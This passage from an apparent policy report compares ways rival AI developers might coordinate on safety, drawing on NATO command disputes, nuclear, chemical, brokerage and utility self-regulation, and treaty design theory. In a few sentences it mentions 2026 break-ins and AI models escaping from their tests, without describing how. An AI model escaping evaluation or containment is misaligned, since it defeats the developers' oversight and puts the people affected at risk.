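Attacks stayed high for three years after the meetings began, so it is difficult to credit the meetings alone. Over the same period, more shipping companies hired armed guards and adopted Best Management Practice, the industry's advice on how ships can protect themselves. Maritime Professional's *Piracy Threat Still a Real Concern Finds SHADE Conference* (2013) describes a SHADE conference that had both private security and best practice on its agenda. Naval patrols, guards and better precautions all spread at about the same time, so the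 yearly totals don't show how much each contributed.

Naval officers were also cautious about whether the success would last. In EU NAVFOR's *43rd SHADE Conference*, the British commodore Steve Dainton credited it to both the navies and the shipping industry's precautions, but warned that conditions in Somalia would still allow piracy to return at any time. Pirates had attacked again shortly before the 41st conference. The navies and shipping companies could still meet through SHADE to discuss the new attacks, which is an advantage of keeping a light arrangement going after the emergency is over.

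### Pristina airfield, 1999

NATO's entry into Kosovo tested what the head of an integrated command could order. In June 1999, after three months of bombing, NATO troops were waiting in Macedonia to enter Kosovo, and a column of Russian soldiers was heading for the airfield at Pristina. General Wesley Clark, an American, was NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and Lieutenant-General Sir Michael Jackson, who was British, commanded the force on the ground.

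Fox (1999) reports in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps* that on 11 June Clark ordered French and British airborne troops to seize the airfield. British paratroopers were already standing by with their helicopters, but Jackson refused to send them. Finn (1999) reports in *General Jackson \`refused orders'* that Jackson told Clark, "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you."

Both generals then asked for political support, but only Jackson received it. The Russians occupied the airfield without a fight. On 16 June, Jackson sent the Russian troops 15,000 litres of bottled water at their commander's request, the British prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999).

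These details come largely from press reports of that summer and autumn. The British government tried to play down the quarrel, and The Irish Times' *\`Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* quotes a spokesman who would admit only to "discussions" between the two men. But the reports agree that Clark could not make a British general carry out the order once London backed his refusal.

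The system failed as a chain of command, but the refusal may not have been a mistake. If Jackson was right about the danger, his link to his own government gave NATO a useful check on a risky order, though nobody can know how the Russians would have responded to a NATO landing.

### Split commands and national caveats in Afghanistan

Two foreign missions operated in Afghanistan after 2001. The United States led Operation Enduring Freedom, which fought the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The International Security Assistance Force, or ISAF, began as a UN-authorised force to secure Kabul, and NATO later took it over and extended it across the country. *Unity of Command in Afghanistan*, an American military paper, criticises the 2006 arrangement, when an American headquarters handed the ground war to ISAF. US Central Command, US Special Operations Command and NATO then shared responsibility for operations.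 The paper calls this an unprecedented departure from unity of command and recommends a single commander for the area.

National caveats, the restrictions governments placed on the troops they sent, further divided ISAF. Each contingent had an officer with a "red card" who could tell the ISAF commander that his country would not take part in an operation. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) puts the number of known restrictions at between 50 and 80. Some barred troops from particular regions or from offensive operations, while others required an officer to telephone home for permission.

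Germany's restrictions on its troops hampered joint operations. The troops largely had to stay in the north, and until 2009 they could use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or imminent. German teams trained Afghan army battalions, but when a battalion left to fight in another region, its German trainers stayed behind. French trainers could travel with their battalions if the French government agreed. Canadian officers said that after a large prison break in 2008, a French team and its Afghan battalion arrived about 24 hours late because they had to wait for permission.

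Saideman and Auerswald studied why some governments restricted their troops more than others. They conducted about 85 interviews with officers and officials and concluded that the number of people who had to agree mattered. In a coalition government, parties that doubt the mission can demand restrictions, known as caveats, in return for their support. Removing a caveat requires another round of bargaining, so caveats tend to stay. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can impose many caveats or none.

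The table groups the 16 countries that had at least 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009, following Saideman and Auerswald's classification.

| Type of government | Loose restrictions | Medium | Tight | Medium, then loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Denmark | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey | None |
| Presidential, single-party or other | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Australia | Romania, Spain | Canada, France |

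Seven of the eight countries in the coalition group had medium or tight restrictions, while restrictions in countries outside it varied widely. Turkey's place in the group is doubtful because a single party had governed it since 2002, but without Turkey the pattern still holds for six of seven countries. The sample is small, and many of the rules were secret, so Saideman and Auerswald had to judge how tight they were from interviews, press reports and the few documents they could obtain.

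They found that when one person could decide how much freedom a country's officers had, that person's past experience affected the decision. In the early years, Canadian officers in Afghanistan had to ask Ottawa before any risky operation, and an answer could take a day or more. Ray Henault, then head of Canada's armed forces, had been influenced by a scandal in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death. Rick Hillier, who succeeded him in 2005, had commanded ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, and had needed Ottawa's help to overrule a Canadian colonel who would not release troops to him. Under Hillier, Canadian officers could act first and explain afterwards.

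France loosened its restrictions after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president in 2007. This part of the theory is less well tested than the part about coalitions, because Saideman and Auerswald developed it from the same interviews they use to illustrate it.

They also considered three other explanations:

- **Threat.** Countries that had suffered attacks by al-Qaeda might be expected to give their troops more freedom. Spain had lost 191 people in the 2004 Madrid bombings and still imposed tight caveats, while Poland had suffered no such attack and imposed few.
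- **Public opinion.** Average support for the mission was only 21% in Poland and 35% in Britain, and both had loose restrictions. It was 38% in Germany, which had tight ones.
- **National culture.** Germany's history helps to explain its caution, but culture changes slowly and Canada's rules changed within months of Hillier's appointment.

Caveats also affected a country's influence. Canada seems to have had more influence in Afghanistan than Germany, despite having fewer troops there, because Canadian soldiers would do what ISAF asked. Auerswald and Saideman later extended the research to more than 250 interviews for their book *NATO in Afghanistan*, and again found that coalition governments limited their forces differently from presidential and single-party governments.

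### Refusals, rivals and setbacks

In all three cases with a joint commander, governments kept a way to refuse his orders. The Beauvais agreement allowed an appeal on one stated ground, ISAF's members could use "red cards" to refuse orders, and London supported Jackson's refusal. Even NATO's promise of mutual defence lets each member decide how to respond to an attack on another.

Unwritten restrictions on troops do more damage than written ones, because a commander may discover them only when he needs the troops. More than one senior officer told Saideman and Auerswald that unstated caveats were "insidious". Clark had the same problem at Pristina, where he learned the limit of his authority only when he gave an order. A commander who knows about a written restriction can plan around it, as Hillier did when he used other countries' troops in place of Canadians.

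Looser forms brought in governments that would probably never have accepted a common commander. Chinese and Russian officers attended SHADE alongside NATO's, and Arab armies fought beside American ones in 1991. But attracting rivals to SHADE was unusually easy, because every trading nation wanted the pirates gone and no navy had to give up anything important to attend. Its success is weaker evidence that a loose forum would attract rivals when one member's restraint would give another an advantage.

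Joint authority tended to grow after a setback, though most of the evidence for this comes from one war. The Supreme War Council followed a defeat in Italy, and Foch's appointment followed a defeat in France. The clearest example is Haig, who accepted Foch's authority only weeks after rejecting a much smaller loss of control. Greenhalgh argues that the council's existence also made a supreme commander easier to accept when the crisis came.

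The other cases fit less well. Pirate attacks roughly doubled between 2008 and 2011, but SHADE remained a voluntary meeting. In Afghanistan, violence spread into the German sector in 2009, and Germany's defence minister responded by relaxing some of the limits on his troops. This made the troops more useful to ISAF but gave its commander no new power over them.

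## How have competing companies coordinated safety in other industries?

Four American industries have coordinated safety in different ways. Nuclear plant operators pay a joint body to inspect them. Chemical companies adopted common rules that each company applied at its own plants. Stockbrokers must belong to a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. A government agency oversees that organisation. Electric utilities lend one another repair crews after storms and let the borrowing utility direct the work.

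### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals' engineers

The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators feared that another accident at any plant would threaten all of them. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged that the self-regulation that followed was surprisingly successful.

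The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 2010 disaster as a possible model for oil companies. It found that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then gave the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

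Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it then and there. At the dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4.

These meetings made chief executives pay attention to individual plants. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear station but knew less about some of its coal plants (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

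Grades also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, charges less for plants with good grades. A policyholder that leaves INPO must show the insurer that it has equivalent oversight, and by the time of the commission's report no operator had left. INPO cannot fine anyone, but these insurance terms give utilities a financial reason to follow its advice.

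INPO's authority took time to develop. Some members challenged it during INPO's first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The turning point came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where INPO inspectors had reported serious problems since December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

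INPO described its current powers in a chapter of a nuclear safety report published by the NRC. It has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and about 375 staff, including those on loan. If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the member's chief executive, then to the member's board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO also commits to ensuring that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility has not reported.

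Members must keep INPO's reports confidential and may not use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read what they said. But secrecy prevents the public from judging how strict the inspections are. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused INPO of inspecting plants too leniently, and has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

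### Did the institute make reactors safer?

American reactors perform better than they did when INPO began. According to federal energy statistics, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. The oil spill commission reported that the industry had cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its 1980s level and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Nuclear News reported in *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category of the NRC's public ratings for 2025.

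It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, including those on emergency planning. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, since a plant can run without interruption while a hidden fault gets worse.

Changes in ownership are another possible cause. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent power companies bought almost half of the country's 103 reactors. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, linked deregulation and mergers to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly because reactors spent less time out of service. These changes came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s, when INPO was already operating, but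 they probably account for some of the later ones.

In an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gave most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. INPO's most plausible contribution was finding weak plants early and making their owners act. Peach Bottom is good evidence of this because the inspectors' warnings came first, then the NRC's shutdown, then the executives' departure. The national averages are weaker evidence because much else changed at the same time.

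### Responsible Care: common rules without inspectors

American chemical companies launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash, who studied such programmes, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

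The programme was a parallel arrangement. All members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check.

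In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used a federal inventory of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Their sample included 130 member companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

A simple comparison of total emissions would have been misleading, because members were larger and some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. King and Lenox therefore made two adjustments:

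- **Toxicity.** They weighted each chemical by the inverse of the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. That amount is one pound for highly toxic chemicals such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.
- **Size and product.** For every year and every branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. A plant's relative emissions are its actual emissions minus this estimate, on a standardised scale, so a positive score means that it is dirtier than similar plants.

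Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same branch and then improved more slowly. The difference in yearly improvement was 0.045 points on the standardised scale, about a ninth of the typical variation between companies. It was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in a stricter one that compared each company only with itself over time, though that analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed them down.

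The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible reason is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which members follow the codes, a polluter can join and share the programme's good reputation while doing little to reduce its pollution. Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the least desirable members, and moral hazard when members make less effort once they have its protection.

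The evidence for moral hazard is stronger than the evidence that polluters joined for cover. Companies that already belonged to the association had to adopt Responsible Care when it began, so many of the 1990 members had not joined because of the programme. King and Lenox also found that dirty companies did not rush to join afterwards. Members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start. The study measured only emissions, while the codes also covered matters such as worker safety and emergency planning.

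The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. This was partly because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

### What changed when outsiders began checking

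The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, redesigned the programme in the early 2000s. It replaced the codes with a single management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, as the Duke Chronicle reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Basta, writing in the trade press, later described compliance and auditing as mandatory. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme.

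Certification requires an auditor to confirm that a company has a management system, so the company can no longer simply declare that it has one. But confirming that the system exists does not show that the plant pollutes less. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so their results do not show whether the redesigned programme worked better.

Outsiders also lost some access. The industry abolished the association's Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and its short-lived successor in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay on corporate self-regulation by someone who served on the panel for seven years. The essay concludes that self-regulation can benefit the public but is nowhere near sufficient without government rules.

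### FINRA: compulsory membership under a federal agency

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and has become a model for a proposed AI body. With narrow exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must join, so a brokerage cannot escape FINRA's rules by resigning without giving up most of its business.

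FINRA is much larger than INPO. According to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered individuals, and had operating revenues of about $1.66 billion in 2025. About 60% of this came from regulatory fees on members, and most of the rest came from charges for particular services and contracts with other regulators. FINRA says it costs taxpayers nothing.

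FINRA examines firms, investigates complaints and watches the markets for manipulation. In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms, chosen according to risk, enough to cover at most about 30% of them. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by specific concerns, and referred 1,729 cases to the government or other regulators.

FINRA's penalties include fines, suspensions and permanent bans. In 2025 it barred 187 individuals, suspended 235 individuals and four firms, expelled one firm, and ordered wrongdoers to repay $17.1 million. FINRA may spend fines only on purposes that its board approves, such as investor education and better technology for examinations. This rule reduces the temptation to impose fines to balance the budget.

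The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must file new fees with the SEC, which publishes them for comment, and the SEC examines FINRA's budget, governance and regulatory work. Congress can question both, and its audit office checks how well the SEC does its job. Public representatives sit on FINRA's board alongside representatives of the firms.

### How well has FINRA done?

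FINRA's best-known failure concerned Allen Stanford, whose firm sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA's own review in 2009 found that examiners had missed several chances to investigate, despite warnings from a number of sources between 2003 and 2005. FINRA had legal powers, compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, but these did not help while the warnings were not followed up.

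Other critics think FINRA has become too lenient. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The drop could reflect weaker enforcement or better behaviour. FINRA has also expanded a programme that lets firms correct some problems informally, which would lower the count without necessarily leaving investors worse off.

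FINRA also has a conflict of interest. Its members pay its fees, and they received $150 million in rebates in 2025. They help write its rules and sometimes judge disciplinary cases, and FINRA values their expertise. Some brokers complain instead that a private organisation has too much government power. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body may therefore need a public agency's approval before it can put a company out of business, even when membership is compulsory.

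### Electric utilities: borrowed crews, agreed terms

After a hurricane or ice storm, an electric utility may need several times as many repair workers as it employs, so utilities lend each other crews, usually for days or weeks. Most large investor-owned utilities belong to regional mutual assistance groups, which match requests with available crews. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, publishes standard principles for lending crews.

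The companies agree on terms before a storm. The company borrowing crews pays the lender's costs, usually including travel, and accepts most of the legal liability. It tells the visiting crews where to work and which local safety procedures to follow. The workers remain employees of the lender, which decides how many to send and can call them home if its own customers need them. The borrower's authority is close to what the military calls tactical control.

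In 2012, Hurricane Sandy cut power to about 8 million customers across the north-eastern United States. Utilities in several regions needed help at once, and the regional groups had no good way to divide the available crews. Companies outside the storm's path sent tens of thousands of workers, but those that thought the storm might reach them had reason to keep their crews at home. The industry then created a national procedure for pooling and allocating crews in the largest emergencies.

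Lending crews works well partly because utilities rarely compete for the same customers. Each utility also expects to need help one day, and one that always refused to lend would probably get less help from its neighbours. The borrower can easily see whether the crews have arrived and power is restored, so it does not need an inspector to check that the lender kept its promise. Lending engineers to a rival AI developer would be more difficult, because they might see the rival's trade secrets.

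Companies can also share equipment, which reveals less. American nuclear operators maintain two response centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can deliver generators and pumps to any plant within 24 hours, according to the NRC. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, four oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared system for containing future blowouts. The oil spill commission warned that such readiness can fade. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the industry promised to fund research into spill response, but neglected the promise as memories of the accident faded.

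### Does private coordination need a government behind it?

The table compares the arrangements, with Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s, before outside checks.

| Arrangement | Expulsion and fines | What outsiders can see | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Can suspend members but not fine them; low grades raise insurance costs | Industry averages, but no plant's grade or report | The NRC licenses and inspects plants, and can shut them down |
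| Responsible Care | Could expel members but had not done so | Who belonged, and emissions data collected by the government | Agencies regulated pollution, but none enforced the codes |
| FINRA | Can fine, suspend and expel firms, and bar individuals | Rules, finances and disciplinary actions | The SEC supervises FINRA, and the law makes membership compulsory |
| Utility mutual assistance | No fines; a company that refuses to help risks being refused | Whether crews come and power returns | Regulators oversee the utilities, but lending is voluntary |

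Responsible Care is the strongest evidence that private rules need outside enforcement, because King and Lenox could compare its members with non-members. They suspect that INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not because INPO had fewer members, its members competed less, and the NRC could punish any that refused to cooperate. They propose that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. Their study did not test this hypothesis, which they drew from two industries.

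The oil spill commission reached a similar view from cases in which regulators had left oversight to companies. In 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns failed to allow for a sharp fall in house prices, and four years later the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it fundamentally flawed. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise left coal ash storage to a voluntary industry plan. In 2008, a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission chose these examples because they went badly, so they show that self-policing can fail disastrously but not how often it does.

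The best counterevidence is mutual assistance, in which companies regularly send workers hundreds of miles without a regulator ordering them to. King and Lenox also note that researchers have found many successful private agreements to protect fisheries and forests. But they point out that overfishing directly harms the people who fish, whereas pollution harms a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which the company can also protect through public relations.

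AI developers face dangers that can harm both themselves and others. The break-ins of July 2026, for example, hit OpenAI's own research cluster as well as Hugging Face. Private coordination is more likely to work when the danger would harm the developers themselves, and when they can see that promised help arrives. It is less likely to work when a company can hide poor safety practices and others would bear the damage.

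None of these cases shows what companies would do without government involvement. Utilities lend crews voluntarily, but regulators expect them to restore power and usually let them recover reasonable storm costs from customers. Regulators could revoke nuclear operators' licences. Even the finding that Responsible Care members were doing no better than non-members depended on emissions reports that federal law required.

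The body that sets the standards also needs some distance from the industry's lobbyists. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, because it believes this would damage its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute lobbied for oil companies and also wrote their safety standards, and industry officials told the oil spill commission that the standards had fallen to a level that almost every operator could easily meet.

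Government backing can weaken after an industry has come to depend on it. In a recent paper, NRC staff proposed changes to reactor inspections, partly in response to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". If federal inspections became lighter, INPO would still have its grades, private meetings and link to insurance. But at Peach Bottom, despite years of INPO warnings, the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC had closed the plant.

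## How should formality match urgency and duration?

An arrangement that can start at once suits an urgent problem, while a more formal one, which takes longer to set up, is more worthwhile when the problem will last. Urgency here means how soon serious harm will follow if nobody acts, and duration means how long the participants will need to work together. A problem can be both urgent and long. The break-in at Hugging Face was over within days, but the wider problem of models escaping from their tests lasted for months.

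Political scientists who study how governments choose between informal and binding arrangements broadly agree that informal ones are faster. They disagree about what to do when the future is uncertain, and about whether an imminent threat brings partners together or drives them to act alone.

### Speed, secrecy and easy revision

Governments often settle important matters without a treaty. Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, describes informal agreements as the most common form of international cooperation. They let governments avoid a public pledge and a fight over ratification, agree quickly and quietly, and change or abandon the terms later. The United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

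The same qualities make an informal promise hard to rely on. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited nuclear weapons. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan confirmed this only in May 1982, and did not make clear which parts he would observe. Within two years he accused the Soviet government of violations, and the Soviet government later accused the United States in return.

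Another of Lipson's examples, the CIA and Israel's Mossad, is closer to the position of rival companies because the two agencies exchange information while spying on each other. They have had written understandings since 1951, but it is still not always clear which kinds of spying violate them. AI developers that exchange warnings while competing for the same engineers and customers could have similar disputes over what a liaison contact may pass on.

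*Organization without Delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) extends the argument from agreements to organisations. An informal intergovernmental organisation, such as the G7, meets regularly but has no treaty or independent staff. States use these bodies when they want flexibility, control over information and little bureaucracy, and when a crisis leaves no time for formal procedures. In August 2011, for example, the G20 countries held an unannounced conference call about falling financial markets and published no agenda or minutes.

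Informal bodies can also last a long time. Vabulas and Snidal's earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), lists 29 of them, with between 4 and 131 members. The Paris Club, in which creditor governments renegotiate other countries' debts, was 55 years old by then. The GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, ran for 47 years with a borrowed secretariat. So a long-lasting problem does not in itself require a formal organisation. Vabulas and Snidal think states need a formal organisation when members have a strong reason to cheat, because an informal body cannot monitor or punish them.

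These explanations assume that states pick the form that best solves a shared problem, as does most existing research, according to Roger's *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016). Power may also affect the choice. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that countries outside the G8 could see it as a place where strong states settle questions before the International Monetary Fund meets. The largest AI developers might likewise prefer a small, informal group partly because it keeps others out.

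### Uncertainty and fixed terms

Koremenos, a political scientist who studies how states design treaties, instead recommends responding to uncertainty with a binding agreement that has an end date. Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that an end date can make a promise more credible. A government has less reason to break terms it can renegotiate in a few years than permanent terms that might come to harm its interests.

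For example, the 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas to raise and steady the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A fixed term made agreement possible because every country could accept the quotas for a limited period. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused to join an agreement without an end date.

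Koremenos reports in her book *The Continent of International Law* that the typical international agreement has a fixed term. Her random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than 80% of the economic agreements have a fixed term, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she found that states use fixed terms more when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less when such terms are burdensome.

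One team of coders classified the problems that the agreements addressed and another recorded the terms, to reduce the risk that knowing the terms would influence how coders classified the problems. The sample shows how states design formal agreements, but it does not show that fixed terms made them work better. It also leaves out the unregistered deals that interest Lipson.

Renegotiation works best when the parties can learn from experience. In Koremenos's model (*Loosening the Ties that Bind*, 2001), they gradually discover how an agreement divides its gains, but random variation in the results weakens the case for renegotiating. AI developers would probably face a lot of this variation. If one company fell behind during a six-month limit on training, its rivals might blame its research choices rather than the limit.

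A fixed term also matters less if anyone can leave early. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, model an agreement that favours one party, but neither knows at first which one. A party leaves once it has seen enough to believe that the agreement favours the other. The agreement may end too soon or last too long, and vague terms make it last longer because the parties learn more slowly. A vague promise to pause dangerous work might therefore last longer than a precise one, but it would be hard to check whether companies were keeping it.

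### Acting alone now or together later

*Power, Arms, and Allies* (Kreps, 2007) asks why the United States seeks partners for military interventions that it could carry out alone. Kreps answers that the drawbacks of a coalition come before its benefits, an argument she later developed in *Coalitions of Convenience* (2011). Before the 1991 Gulf War, American officials spent almost four months winning Soviet support for the use of force. They wanted to be free to attack from 1 January, the Soviet government preferred 31 January, and France brokered a compromise of 15 January. In return for the delay, the United States got allies who paid about two thirds of the war's costs and supplied a fifth of the personnel.

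Her model has two periods, now and later. Let u₀ and u₁ be a state's payoffs from acting alone in each period, and m₀ and m₁ its payoffs from acting with partners. Let δ be the weight it gives to the future, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as the present. Partners are worth having if:

m₀ + δm₁ > u₀ + δu₁

Acting alone pays more now and acting together pays more later, so this is the same as:

δ > (u₀ − m₀) / (m₁ − u₁)

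Suppose acting alone is worth 3 points more now and having partners is worth 5 points more later. The state should then seek partners only if δ, the weight it gives later payoffs relative to present ones, is above 0.6. An imminent threat lowers δ, because a state that fears for its survival this month cares less about sharing costs next year.

*When Does the Mission Determine the Coalition?* (Kreps, 2008) tests the theory on Afghanistan, where the United States fought largely alone at first and relied on many partners after the main combat. This pattern fits the theory, but it does not prove that the urgency of the threat was the cause, because Kreps also expects states to want partners when an operation will be long and expensive, which would produce the same result.

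### Trust without a shared history

Bargaining takes less time if strangers can trust one another quickly. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) uses "swift trust" to mean the confidence that lets temporary teams work together. The members have no time to learn one another's track records, so they rely largely on roles. For example, a surgeon can work with an unfamiliar anaesthetist because both know what an anaesthetist does.

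Clear roles also seem to help in emergencies. Curnin, Owen and colleagues (2015), in *Role Clarity, Swift Trust and Multi-Agency Coordination*, interviewed 32 liaison officers from three Australian emergency centres and identified clear roles as an important reason temporary organisations formed successfully. *How to create trust quickly*, based on a survey of 172 project managers, finds that some of seven possible sources of swift trust matter more than others. Both studies record what participants believed, which may differ from what made their teams succeed.

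Swift trust may not be enough for complicated work. McMaster (2011) studied how soldiers and civilian agencies protected Walham electricity substation from a flood in England in July 2007. McMaster concludes that effective coordination in a major emergency requires a shared understanding and a high level of trust, and that both take effort to build. An AI company's engineers might quickly trust a rival's security chief to pass on a warning, but they would probably need much longer before letting that person into their computing clusters.

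### Where the predictions conflict

Lipson, Vabulas and Snidal expect uncertainty to favour informal arrangements, while Koremenos expects it to favour formal agreements with end dates. The better choice may depend on whether participants are tempted to cheat. Coffee exporters could profit by selling more than their quotas, so their agreement needed importing countries to enforce it. By the same reasoning, an informal arrangement could suit developers who each prefer to cooperate if the others do (an assurance game), but developers who would gain by cheating even if the others cooperate (a prisoner's dilemma) would need a binding rule with a short term.

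The theories also disagree about emergencies. Kreps expects an imminent threat to make a powerful state act alone, while Vabulas and Snidal expect governments to consult informally. Britain and France went further when they appointed Foch in 1918. One likely reason is that neither army could have stopped the German attack alone, whereas Kreps studies a country strong enough to manage without its allies. An AI developer can be in either position. OpenAI could stop its own tests in July 2026 without asking anyone, but it could not search Anthropic's records.

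A standing group may not be good preparation for a crisis. Vabulas and Snidal think regular meetings build trust that helps later. Weitsman (2011), in *Wartime Alliances versus Coalition Warfare*, warns that the egalitarian procedures that hold an alliance together in peacetime are badly suited to quick decisions in war. Both could be right, so developers could use a forum to get to know one another and agree on a separate, faster procedure for emergencies.

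### When does a joint body repay the wait?

The following calculation uses invented numbers to compare liaison with a joint body:

- Liaison starts at once, costs 1 to set up and brings a net benefit of 1.8 a week.
- A joint body takes 26 weeks and costs 20 to set up, then brings a net benefit of 5 a week.

If the problem lasts T weeks, liaison is worth 1.8T − 1. The body is at work for only T − 26 weeks, so for problems longer than 26 weeks it is worth 5(T − 26) − 20, or 5T − 150. The two are equal when:

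5T − 150 = 1.8T − 1

3.2T = 149

T ≈ 46.6

Liaison is better for problems that last less than about 47 weeks, even though a more formal body does nearly three times as much good per week once it is running.

Developers can also do both, using liaison while they build the body and then letting the body take over. From week 26, the body adds 3.2 a week, the difference between 5 and 1.8, and it has to repay its set-up cost of 20:

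3.2(T − 26) = 20

T = 32.25

Building the body now pays if the problem lasts more than about 32 weeks.

Preparation makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the body already exists in outline, with agreed rules and named staff, and can start at once for the same 20:

5T − 20 = 1.8T − 1

3.2T = 19

T ≈ 5.9

It then beats liaison after only about 6 weeks. The table gives the total value of each option for problems of different lengths.

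| Length of problem | Liaison only | New body only | Liaison, then new body | Prepared body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.2 | −20 | −13.8 | 0 |
| 20 weeks | 35 | −20 | 15 | 80 |
| 40 weeks | 71 | 50 | 95.8 | 180 |
| 52 weeks | 92.6 | 110 | 155.8 | 240 |
| 104 weeks | 186.2 | 370 | 415.8 | 500 |

Developers rarely know how long a problem will last. Suppose it will last either 20 weeks or 104. If they start building a formal body while liaison runs, they waste 20 in the short case and gain 229.6 in the long one. Starting early is worthwhile on average if the chance of the long case is above 20 ÷ 249.6, or about 8%, so it can make sense to start building a body that will probably not be needed.

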